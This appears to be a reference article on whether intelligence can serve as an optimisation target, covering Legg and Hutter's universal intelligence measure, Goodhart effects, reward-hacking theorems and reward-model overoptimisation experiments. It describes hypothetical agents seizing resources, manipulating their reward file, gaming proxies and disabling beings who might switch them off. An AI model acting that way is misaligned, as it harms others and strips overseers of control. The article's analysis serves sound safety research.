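# Can intelligence be specified as an optimisation target?

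## What it means to give an agent intelligence as its goal

In artificial intelligence research, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions in response. Designers build most agents for a particular purpose, such as winning a game or answering questions. They could also make intelligence itself the purpose, so that the agent acts to bring about as much intelligence as possible. But most definitions treat intelligence as an ability to achieve goals, so the instruction to maximise intelligence doesn't specify what the agent should be able to achieve. A person who sets out to get as fit as possible has a milder version of this problem, because marathon runners and weightlifters need different kinds of fitness.

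The gap also appears in discussions of artificial general intelligence, which roughly means AI that can do most of what people can do. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026), a paper on how to govern optimisation in AI systems, points out that most working definitions of the term describe capability and don't specify which goals the system pursues.

### Agents, environments and rewards

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) explain the basic vocabulary with a game of chance. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle, the player guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins, a wrong one wins nothing, and the game repeats.

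The player is the agent. The environment is whatever receives the agent's actions and sends something back, here the coins, the tossing and the payout. After each round the player receives an observation (how the coins fell) and a reward, which is a number the agent is meant to accumulate, here one dollar or nothing. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its next action from everything that has happened so far. With fair coins, the best policy is "always guess one", because one head comes up half the time. It earns 50 cents a round on average, while always guessing none or always guessing two earns 25. If each coin lands heads more than two times in three, guessing two pays better. Unlike "always guess one", a policy that keeps count of past results will adjust to this.

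A target is the quantity that designers set an agent, or its training process, to maximise. In the coin game, the target is money won. A proxy is a measurable score that stands in for something nobody can measure directly. Suppose a teacher runs the game to find out which pupils have a feel for probability. Winnings are then a proxy for that feel, but a pupil who has ten lucky rounds or swaps in a weighted coin can score well without having it. The more the pupils care about winning, the more they will swap coins. This is a small example of a Goodhart effect, in which the pressure to optimise a proxy makes it a less accurate measure of what it stood for.

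To define intelligence, Legg and Hutter reviewed ten definitions by psychologists. Alfred Binet, who developed the first modern intelligence test, wrote of adapting oneself to circumstances. W. F. Dearborn described intelligence as learning or profiting by experience, and Robert Sternberg as skill at attaining whatever a person wants out of life, whether good grades or a career in basketball. Nearly all the definitions involve someone dealing, well or badly, with surroundings they do not fully know in advance. Legg and Hutter concluded that an agent's intelligence is how well it can achieve goals across many different environments.

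Legg and Hutter deliberately left the goals in their definition of intelligence unspecified, since people's goals differ, but they thought an agent must have some goal. They grant that an agent without one might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but argue that its intelligence would be "unobservable" and of no practical consequence. They supply the objective through a reward signal, which works much as treats do in training a dog. Narrowly speaking, the dog has one fixed goal, more treats, but the trainer can use it to teach many different tricks. Similarly, whoever designs the environment decides what earns reward, and so decides what a successful agent does. Legg and Hutter's formal measure, universal intelligence or Υ, is an agent's expected reward over all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more.

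The ability also differs from success on any given occasion. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner repeatedly points to a ten-dollar note on a table and asks "Yes or no?" In the first twelve rounds, the player wins the note by saying yes and loses it by saying no. In the thirteenth, the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes, but the player has no way of knowing this. A less intelligent player who never spotted the pattern may say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still count yes as the intelligent answer, because it was most likely to succeed given what the player knew.

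Intelligence is an odd goal for an agent because it depends on how the agent would perform across many situations, most of which it will never meet. It is also undefined until someone specifies which situations count and what success in them means. An agent whose only goal was to be good at achieving goals would have nothing to be good at until someone else supplied those specifications. This follows from Legg and Hutter's definition, though they do not draw the conclusion themselves, since they were defining a measure and did not need to ask what would happen if an agent adopted it as a goal.

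### Efficient learning and good prediction

Another family of definitions, which treats intelligence as the ability to learn, might avoid the problem. The psychologist H. Woodrow gave an early version, "the capacity to acquire capacity". The most developed version comes from Chollet (2019), who argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that engineers can produce skill at any single task by giving a system enough built-in knowledge or training data. Such a system can play superb chess and be useless at everything else. When a person plays chess well, we rightly infer intelligence, because the person must have learned chess with faculties that also serve for other things. We cannot make the same inference about a chess program, which Chollet regards as a product of its programmers' intelligence.

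Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar amounts of practice on tasks that neither knew about beforehand, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent. His formal definition also accounts for how much the behaviour needed in the final test differs from the behaviour that was enough in training.

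Chollet's view is closer to Legg and Hutter's than it looks, since an agent that learns slowly will also collect less reward in an unfamiliar environment. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) compares six families of definition and objects that human intelligence would decline with age on Chollet's account, because children learn more readily than adults. Chen also imagines one student who learns the first nine-tenths of a subject quickly and then slows down, and another who starts slowly and is quicker at the end. It is hard to say which of them learns more efficiently.

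Chollet's account does not supply the goal either. He assumes that his systems aim to produce skilled programs and says that he does not try to model why they do. He also needs a function that assigns each task a value, so that skill at one can count for more than skill at another, and he calls the choice of values a subjective frame of reference. Someone who wanted human-like intelligence would give high values to tasks that matter in human life and no value to the rest.

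Another family of definitions identifies intelligence with prediction. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google is a prominent advocate. According to a summary by MIT's Poggio Lab, his book *What is Intelligence?* argues that intelligence is prediction, whatever material does the predicting, and that it extends from the first self-replicating molecules to present AI. *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025), Harvard's report on one of his talks, defines intelligence as the ability to predict and influence the future.

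The added word "influence" matters a good deal, as an example from Chen shows. Two people correctly foresee rain, but only one takes an umbrella. If intelligence is only prediction, they are equally intelligent, and a system that forecasts earthquakes is intelligent too. Chen therefore adds a second requirement, the ability to benefit from one's predictions. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) reaches a similar view from five established definitions, including Legg and Hutter's. Prediction alone satisfies none of them, but the paper identifies four properties that together would satisfy all five: motivation, prediction of what one's actions will lead to, an understanding of cause and effect, and learning from experience.

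These are good reasons to doubt that prediction is the whole of intelligence, but adding benefit or motivation to prediction leaves the goal unspecified again. Somebody has to say what counts as a benefit, or what the agent is motivated to do. A pure prediction score avoids this problem because it specifies exactly what the agent should pursue, but it leaves out most of what people mean when they call someone intelligent for acting sensibly.

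### Three readings of the instruction

Suppose that somebody has settled all this and written down a score. "Maximise it" can still mean three things.

- On the selection reading, designers measure many candidate policies and keep the one that scores highest.
- On the own-score reading, the agent's utility, the quantity by which it ranks outcomes, is its own score.
- On the any-system reading, the agent works to raise the score of any system it can, itself included.

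This division is this reference's own and does not come from the works cited above. A chess program shows why it is useful. Legg and Hutter remark that if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would remain a formidable player, while Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would be useless until engineers reworked it. Suppose, then, that a program's score is the share of games it wins across a hundred chess variants, with the rules of each given to it only when play begins. This is still a toy measure, but it rewards some learning and some breadth.

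Under selection, engineers enter a thousand candidate programs in a chess tournament and keep the winner. The engineers do the maximising, and the winner may do nothing but play chess. It doesn't have to represent the score internally, or have any use for extra computers or a rival's misfortunes outside the game. But the engineers still get whatever scored highest, so if the tournament software wrongly awards wins for illegal moves, the winner may well be a program that makes them.

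If the program's utility is its own score, playing well is only one way to raise it. More processors would also help, as would an advance copy of the rules, opponents with slow machines, or access to the file that holds the results. Legg and Hutter (2006) observe in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* that an agent with complete control over its rewards could give itself the maximum for ever, and that their framework would then become meaningless.

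A program that promotes chess ability in any system has no special reason to favour its own play. It could rewrite a weaker engine or hand its processors over to a better one. It could also coach schoolchildren, and if coaching raised their scores, it would have a reason to keep coaching even those who would rather do something else.

The three programs differ most when a stronger rival appears. The selected program plays against it. The own-score program gains if the rival breaks down, provided the two have to play each other. The any-system program gains if the rival gets even stronger. The score and the rules of chess are the same in all three cases, so knowing the score is not enough to predict what the agent will do.

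In practice, selecting policies by their score may produce an own-score agent, one that has the score as its own goal, even if nobody meant to build one. If engineers select hard enough among policies that can act on the wider world, a policy that pursues the score by every available route will tend to beat one that only plays well. This is an inference, and experiments are needed to establish how often it happens. Evidence about selected policies therefore does not automatically apply to own-score agents, or vice versa.

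### Effects on other beings

With the slowed opponents and the reluctant schoolchildren, an agent's pursuit of a score affects others. Four such effects form the checklist for every candidate target from here on. The list is again this reference's own, though parts of it have a long history in the literature on AI risk.

- Taking resources: the agent uses energy, land, materials or computing power that others need. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) discusses the claim that agents with most possible final goals have a default tendency to seek power, at least if they are good at matching means to ends.
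- Steering or narrowing choices: the agent influences what others decide, or reduces the options they have to decide between, because certain decisions suit its score better.
- Using beings as material: the agent treats their bodies or minds as parts for something else. The stock example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which ends by converting all available matter into them, people included.
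- Removing beings as obstacles: the agent kills, confines or disables others because they might interfere, for instance by switching it off.

An agent can cause one of these without the others, and it can cause any of them without having an aim that concerns the beings affected. The paperclip maximiser, for example, has no hostility towards people but would use them because they are made of matter it can turn into paperclips.

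The list covers more than survival. Respect for autonomy, meaning respect for a being's standing to run its life by its own choices, also rules out some targets whose maximisers would leave everybody alive. Suppose an agent provides a town with food, shelter and excellent medicine. It also arranges which jobs exist, what news arrives and who meets whom, because it has found that doing so raises its score. The inhabitants may live longer than their grandparents did, but they decide hardly anything about their own lives. An agent can keep people alive and well while managing them completely, as people do with the animals they keep.

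Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence*, a paper on the possible motives of artificial agents, briefly describes an argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth that uses a related distinction. Gewirth held that every agent must respect all other agents' rights to freedom and well-being, or else contradict itself. A competent keeper can supply well-being, but freedom is harder because the keeper has to leave alternatives open, avoid manipulating what people believe about them, and accept a refusal. Accepting a refusal is the difficult part for a maximiser. If the refusal lowers its score, the agent has a reason to override it unless the target itself, or some limit on how the agent may pursue it, gives the refusal weight.

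### Why high ability does not settle conduct

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) put forward the orthogonality thesis, that an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent it is. An agent's high ability therefore does not guarantee how it will treat anyone, even if Gewirth were right and the agent could work out his argument.

Armstrong defends a narrower form of the thesis. He argues that any measurable goal can be turned into a reward signal, and that the best methods of maximising reward work for any such signal. Anyone who denies the thesis must hold that, for some goal, no efficient algorithm could exist, even if a whole society spent a million years and huge resources trying to design one. That seems a lot to claim. Armstrong's argument is about which agents are possible, and he accepts that it does not establish which ones people will build.

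Armstrong says the thesis is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. For example, an agent that wants to be much less efficient will not stay intelligent for long. His narrower version of the thesis therefore excludes all goals of this type, including the goal of intelligence on the own-score reading.

A goal of being stupid is a problem for the orthogonality thesis because it limits how intelligent the agent can remain. A goal of becoming more intelligent sets no such limit, but it doesn't give the agent any concern for others either. If anything, it looks worse than an ordinary goal. Armstrong lists becoming more intelligent, along with gathering power, among the things that would help nearly any agent achieve its final goal. A paperclip maximiser has reason to stop improving itself once further improvement yields no more paperclips. An agent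 that pursues intelligence as an end has no such stopping point, unless its score has a maximum that it can reach. These last two points are inferences from Armstrong's argument and go further than he does.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) challenges the basis of the thesis. It calls the paperclip story highly unrealistic because the story assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved, and that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence already includes values. This is persuasive for organisms, but extending it to artificial agents requires a further premise, that systems which engineers train and select will carry values in the same way. The argument would also have to show that other beings could live with those values. A hawk's eyesight, for example,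 evolved to meet the hawk's needs and does not benefit the field mouse. Human intelligence also evolved, yet Armstrong finds scientists of nearly every moral character, including the humanitarian Darwin, the vindictive Newton and Shirō Ishii, whom he counts among the few who did genuine evil when they had the chance.

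## What happens when a stand-in score is optimised hard

A score for intelligence is normally a proxy, so maximising it risks a Goodhart effect. The effect is named after Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four kinds of breakdown: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

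### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Suppose a university wants intelligent students and admits everyone who scores above a certain mark on a test. Some of them are very able, and others were lucky with the questions. The higher the mark, the more luck the successful applicants will have had on average, and if they all sat a second test, their average score would drop. This is called the regressional effect, and Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable because any inexact measure contains some noise.

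In the extremal effect, a relationship that holds over the ordinary range fails at the extremes. People who can repeat long strings of digits also tend to reason well, so digit memory is a fair proxy for intelligence among people. But anyone who searches all possible systems for the longest digit memory will end up with a voice recorder, which cannot reason. Manheim and Garrabrant separate two causes. Sometimes the proxy is only an approximation, as when a straight line fits the middle of a curve. In other cases the relationship itself changes at some boundary, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, notes that the extremal effect is harder to anticipate than the regressional one because the change is sharp.

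The causal effect requires somebody to intervene. Suppose scores on two tests are correlated because the same pupils do well on both. If a teacher coaches everyone in general test technique, scores on both tests rise, but the pupils' rankings on the two tests will probably match less closely than before. The teacher could also intervene more crudely, by changing the marks.

In the adversarial effect, another agent manipulates the score to serve its own aims. The standard story, which may be a legend, comes from colonial India, where the authorities paid for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect the money. The same thing can happen with an intelligence test if an employer hires by score and applicants can buy the questions in advance.

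Selection by score is enough to produce the regressional and extremal effects. The causal and adversarial effects require an agent that acts on the world. An agent whose utility is its own score does this, and its goal differs from that of its designers, who wanted intelligence. It therefore seems exposed to all four effects, although this is an inference from the definitions, and Manheim and Garrabrant do not discuss this case.

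### How much of a high score is luck

The regressional effect is simple to calculate. Suppose an agent's score S is the sum of its true ability V and an error X, where V and X are independent and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. If an agent scores 4, how much ability should we expect it to have?

V and X have the same distribution and contribute to the total in the same way, so their expected values given only the total are equal. Those values add up to 4, so each is 2.

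The longer derivation also gives the uncertainty. The probability density of having V = v and X = 4 − v is proportional to exp(−v²/2) × exp(−(4 − v)²/2). Combining the exponents gives −(v − 2)² − 4. So among agents that score 4, ability has a normal distribution centred on 2, with variance ½. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove a more general formula, which for means of zero becomes

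expected V = S × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

If the error had variance 3, a score of 4 would imply an expected ability of only 1.

The same arithmetic applies to engineers who test 10,000 candidate policies and keep the winner. With both variances at 1, the winner will typically score about 5.4 but have a true ability of about 2.7, while the most able of the 10,000 would have a true ability of about 3.9. The engineers still do far better than they would by picking at random.

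Since expected ability is always half the score in this example, a higher score still predicts higher ability. The engineers can also correct for the effect by halving every score, and *Embedded Agency* suggests that this makes regressional Goodhart the easiest form to beat. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post on the four kinds, suggests that the regressional effect may just be the ordinary result of an imperfect correlation, and not what Goodhart's law is about. This view has some merit, because if more optimisation makes things worse, the calculation above cannot be the whole explanation.

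### When extreme scores carry almost no true value

The reassuring result relied on normal errors. Very large normal errors are so rare that a very high total most likely comes from a fairly large V and a fairly large X together. By contrast, if two strangers have a billion dollars between them, one of them almost certainly has nearly all of it. Distributions like that of wealth are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

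Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove what happens when the error in a score has such a tail. Their theorem needs four conditions:

- True value and error are independent.
- True value has a finite mean.
- The error is subexponential. For very large x, the chance that two independent errors add up to more than x is about twice the chance that a single error exceeds x, as with the two strangers.
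- Extreme true values are much rarer than extreme errors. For some p greater than 1, t^p × Pr(V > t) becomes negligible beside Pr(X > t) as t grows.

Under these conditions, the expected true value of people who score at least t falls back to the population average as t rises, so an extreme score carries no information about ability.

For example, if V stays as before and the error still has a variance of 1 but now has a heavy tail (a rescaled Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom), a score of 10 implies an expected true value of about 0.4, and a score of 20 implies about 0.2. With normal errors, the figures would be 5 and 10. With the heavy-tailed error, someone who chose the agent that scored 20 over the one that scored 10 would on average get the less able agent.

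Kwa and colleagues show that expected true value grows without bound as the score threshold rises, provided that the error has a light enough tail and is independent of the true value, and that the true value has no upper limit. But independence is a strong assumption. They also construct a case without it, in which the score is exactly right for people whose true value is more than one unit from the average, and has a normal error with variance 4 for everyone else. The error has light tails and averages zero in both groups, yet almost all the very highest scores belong to people near the average, because large errors in that group are much more common than true values of that size.

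The theorem also matters for a common safeguard, which is to penalise a policy during training for departing from the policy it started as. Developers usually measure this departure by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the two policies assign more different probabilities to the same actions. When the score's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can act exactly as before nearly all the time and very occasionally produce something with an extremely high score. Its average score can then be arbitrarily high with almost no divergence, while its true value barely changes. Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist, but don't claim that training will usually find them.

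They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, programs trained to predict which answers people will prefer. On 16,000 answers generated by a chat model, the larger model's rewards were roughly normally distributed, which suggests light-tailed errors. They then searched for text constructed to score highly and found nothing extreme enough to change that view. They caution that the search covered a tiny part of the possible text, and that future sources of reward may behave differently.

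El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure determines the outcome. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation does not help the true goal, from a strong form, in which it harms it. The four conditions above lead to the weak form, since true value returns to the average and goes no lower. True value falls below average only if pursuing the score uses up something of value.

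### What the score leaves out

Optimising a stand-in score hard can sacrifice things the score omits when they compete for the same resources. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose score includes only some of them. Increasing any attribute uses limited resources, and every attribute has a minimum. They prove that if the robot's optimisation settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in its score, and raise the score, so its optimisation could not yet have settled.

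In a simple example, 100 units of energy are split between computing, which gets c units, and keeping a habitat liveable, which gets h. The score is √c, a crude measure of how much thinking the energy supports, and the full value is √c + √h. The square roots mean that each extra unit given to either use adds less value than the one before.

| Computing c | Habitat h | Score √c | Full value √c + √h |
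|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| 25 | 75 | 5 | 13.7 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 75 | 25 | 8.7 | 13.7 |
| 99 | 1 | 9.9 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Maximising the score puts all 100 units into computing and leaves h = 0, for a full value of 10. An even split gives 14.1, the highest possible full value. Until the split is even, raising the score also raises the full value, so an observer who watched only the first half of the process would conclude that the score was a good guide. Moving the last unit from habitat to computing lowers the full value the most, because it adds 0.05 to the score and takes 1 from the value of the habitat.

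The loss in this example is limited because an empty habitat counts as zero. If we replace √h with the natural logarithm of h, which may better reflect how much the habitat matters to its inhabitants, full value falls without limit as h approaches zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that optimising any incomplete score eventually makes the person arbitrarily badly off if two conditions hold. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and the minimum of some omitted attribute must be low enough to allow that much harm.

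One illustration of the theory is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but can put only two of these into the score. In a simulation of this system, total value ends up lower than it started, whichever two they choose.

This counts as taking resources on the checklist of effects on others. An intelligence score seems especially prone to causing it, because a measure of a system's performance will normally omit everything that doesn't affect performance. This last point is an inference, and it has an exception if the habitat supplied something that computing needed, such as engineers. The maximiser would then keep as much of the habitat as the engineers required.

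### When nobody can hack a proxy

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy and a true reward hackable if they rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders. If there is no such pair, increasing the proxy can never reduce the true reward, so even an imperfect proxy is safe to optimise as hard as one likes.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy includes only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together. This reverses the owner's preference, so the proxy is hackable. If the proxy includes the attic and the bedroom, it is safe even though it omits the kitchen, because no such reversal occurs among the robot's eight possible choices of rooms.

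That safety disappears if the robot can choose its actions at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, on half of all days, and another cleans only the kitchen, every day. The proxy ranks the attic policy higher, scoring it 0.5 and the kitchen policy 0, but the attic policy's true value is 0.5 and the kitchen policy's is 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. If an agent can vary its action probabilities slightly in every direction, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies as the true reward does or be trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value (the theorem assumes that the true reward is not trivial). We can see why by treating policies as points on a map, where the true reward rises towards the north and the proxy rises towards the north-east. A step slightly south of due east raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Such a step exists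 unless the two directions coincide. The map is a fair picture because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation, so it changes at a constant rate in any given direction.

With finitely many policies, there are only isolated points on the map, and moving between them may never raise the proxy score while lowering the true one. Skalse and colleagues show that some useful unhackable proxy always exists in this case. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this slightly by requiring that the policies not all lie on a single line. It also extends the impossibility result to agents that plan with an inaccurate model of the world. An agent given the correct score to maximise can therefore still prefer the worse of two policies because it mispredicts their consequences, and restricting it to finitely many policies does not guarantee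 that this can be avoided.

Under the definition used in these theorems, a single reversed pair makes a proxy hackable, even if no training process would ever come across it. Skalse and colleagues say this definition is arguably too strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead counts reward hacking only when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than some baseline policy, so the verdict depends on the baseline. In the energy example, the maximiser's full value of 10 is no worse than starting with everything in the habitat, but much worse than starting from an even split. Comparison with the present state is probably more useful to an owner of the habitat who is deciding whether to switch the maximiser on.

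### Measurements on reward models

In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made the first systematic measurements of how a proxy fails when it is optimised hard, using language models that are now long out of date. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at the scale they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled which answer it preferred in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models on those labels. They then optimised against a proxy using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

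The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under best-of-n followed

gold score = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. By this formula the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it began at d = α/β. The researchers chose the formula from experiments with n up to 1,000 and then confirmed it at n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data both delayed the decline.

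Gao and colleagues think α reflects the regressional effect and attribute β, which causes the decline, mostly to the extremal effect. They consider their models too weak to produce the adversarial effect and warn that the curves might not hold for systems that can. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors in these experiments were probably linked to true value, with worse answers tending to have larger errors, because light-tailed, independent errors would not produce a decline at all.

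*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a later survey, reports similar declines even in training methods that use no separate reward model. But the rise and fall is not universal. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that is always too high by the same amount still picks the right answers, and it cites work that identifies conditions for steady improvement, for immediate decline, and for decline followed by improvement. It also describes a case where engineers optimised the wording of a prompt. One change raised the score for how well the system's stated reasons matched the reference reasons. The score went from 23.1% to 80.0% because the system had begun to imitate the vocabulary of the reference reasons, but the system was no more precise at finding defects.

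The most informative recent measurements come from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They repeated the gold-model design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They wanted to know how the amount of data behind a proxy limits what optimisation can achieve. In their account, the true gain over the starting policy is roughly proportional to

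√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. This law accounts for 97 to 99% of the variation in their results.

More optimisation improves the true score only until K, the amount of optimisation, reaches log M, where M is the number of comparisons in the data. Beyond that, it brings no more true gain and risks a decline. More data raises the ceiling, but very slowly. Doubling the maximum gain requires log M to be four times as large, such as by going from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. Aouad and colleagues also prove, in a simplified model, that no method of fitting the proxy can beat a ceiling of this form.

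The gold model in these experiments is itself only a stand-in for what people want, a limitation Gao and colleagues acknowledged in theirs. The curves therefore don't measure any gap between the two, and for an intelligence score that gap might be the larger problem.

### Whether there is a true quantity behind the score

Every result so far involves two quantities, a score and something the score stands for. Manheim and Garrabrant write the goal as a function G that gives each state of the world a number, and assume that the regulator merely lacks full knowledge of G. In the reward-model experiments, the gold model supplied that number by design. Without a quantity like this there can be no Goodhart effect, because there is nothing for the score to diverge from.

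A score for intelligence can therefore fail in two ways. It can be a bad proxy, missing an ability that a better test would detect. It can also fail because there may be no single quantity to measure. Suppose one system scores 9 for learning new languages and 3 for planning, and another scores 5 and 6. If the two abilities count equally, the first system is ahead by 6 to 5.5. If planning counts for 70% of the total, the second is ahead by 5.7 to 4.8. Even if all four scores were accurate, we could not learn which weighting was correct by testing the systems further. This distinction and the conclusions drawn from it here are inferences, not findings of the works above.

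People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which is decent evidence for a general ability in people and gives some support to treating intelligence as a single quantity. But the correlation comes from a population that nobody has optimised for any of the tests. Manheim and Garrabrant's coaching example shows how intervention can weaken this kind of correlation, and the voice recorder suggests that it may not hold at all among arbitrary machines.

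Even if there were no single quantity to measure, some comparisons would still be meaningful. If one system is better than another at everything, every weighting of abilities ranks it higher. But a maximiser will tend to produce systems that different weightings rank differently, because it gives up any amount of a low-weighted ability for a little more of a high-weighted one whenever the trade raises its score. The choice of weights then has the same kind of effect as leaving habitat out of the energy score, and more data cannot correct the weights because they were never an estimate of anything.

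One way to avoid the difficulty is to define intelligence as whatever a particular formula measures. The formula is then no longer a stand-in for something else, so optimising it cannot produce a Goodhart effect in the strict sense. But the system that maximises it may still not be what anyone wanted, depending on the choices built into the formula.

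## The universal intelligence measure and what it leaves to be chosen

Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, written Υ (the Greek letter upsilon), is a formula of this kind. It gives every agent a single number:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent's policy and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the policy's expected total reward in that environment, and K(μ) is the environment's complexity. The sum covers every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate.

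### The terms of the formula

V is harder to define than it seems, because rewards arrive over time and the ranking of two agents can depend on how many rounds are counted. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that soon finds a way to earn 0.9 a round with an explorer that averages 0.2 for 80 rounds and then earns 1.0 a round. The quick agent leads about 90 to 36 after 100 rounds, but the explorer leads 936 to 900 after 1,000.

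A common solution is to discount later rewards, for instance by giving each round's reward 95% of the weight of the one before. An agent with that discount hardly plans more than 20 rounds ahead, and any fixed horizon is too short for some tasks. Looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. Legg and Hutter therefore allow only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Each environment then determines how its rewards are spread over time, and V always lies between 0 and 1.

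Infinitely many environments can't all have equal weight if the weights must add up to a finite, non-zero total, so some must count for more. To decide which, Legg and Hutter appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. If an intelligence test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and gives 58 next. People who answer 10 are applying Occam's razor, perhaps without noticing. Because simple environments get more weight, agents that apply Occam's razor will score better on average.

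Legg and Hutter measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long random string normally has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, which gives the factor 2^(−K(μ)). The weight depends on how hard the environment is to describe, not on how hard it is to do well there, so a complex environment gets a low weight even if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

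Suppose there are only two environments, each lasting two rounds. In every round the agent chooses left or right. Only left earns half a point in the first environment, and only right does in the second. The shortest programs for the two environments are 2 and 5 bits long, so their weights are 2^(−2) = 0.25 and 2^(−5) = 0.03125.

Agent A chooses left nine times out of ten, whatever happens, so its expected reward is 0.9 in the environment that rewards left and 0.1 in the one that rewards right. Agent B starts with right and switches to left if right earned no reward, so it gets 0.5 and 1.0 respectively.

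- Υ(A) = 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.03125 × 0.1 = 0.228
- Υ(B) = 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.03125 × 1.0 = 0.156

Agent A wins because its habit happens to suit the environment with the larger weight, even though A never learns anything and B learns everything there is to know in one round. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, warns that lucky early choices in simple environments may count for more than good choices in very difficult ones.

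The program lengths in this example depend on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. A program that is short on one machine may be long on another, just as it may be in different programming languages. On another machine, the environment that rewards choosing right might take 2 bits and the one that rewards choosing left might take 5. A would then score 0.053 and B 0.266, which reverses their order although neither agent has changed.

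Legg and Hutter point out that K is nearly independent of the machine. Any universal machine can simulate any other, so switching machines adds at most the length of a translation program, or compiler. A 100-bit compiler is negligible when measuring the complexity of a million-bit file. But Υ uses K as an exponent, so a difference of 3 bits changes a weight by a factor of 8, as in the example, and 100 bits changes it by a factor of about 10^30. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that switching machines can change how agents rank, but they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if both machines are simple.

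### Why AIXI has the highest score

Neither A nor B is the best possible agent in the example. Agent C tries left first, keeps choosing it if that brings reward, and otherwise switches to right.

| Agent | Reward where left pays | Reward where right pays | Υ if left-paying is simpler | Υ if right-paying is simpler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: left nine times in ten | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.228 | 0.053 |
| B: right first, then whatever pays | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.156 | 0.266 |
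| C: left first, then whatever pays | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.266 | 0.156 |

C is a miniature version of AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised before he and Legg proposed the measure. AIXI treats each environment's weight as its initial degree of belief that it is in that environment. After every observation, it revises these beliefs, giving less credence to environments that fit the observation poorly. It then considers every possible course of action and takes the first step of the one with the highest expected reward. In the example, AIXI would choose left first because it would believe that the environment that rewards left was eight times as likely as the other.

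At the outset, AIXI maximises its average reward over all computable environments, weighted by 2^(−K(μ)), and Υ is the same average. No agent can therefore have a higher Υ than AIXI, provided that AIXI and the measure use the same reference machine. This is unsurprising, since Legg and Hutter derived Υ from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations. On the machine where the environment that rewards choosing right is simpler, B is the miniature AIXI and C does poorly.

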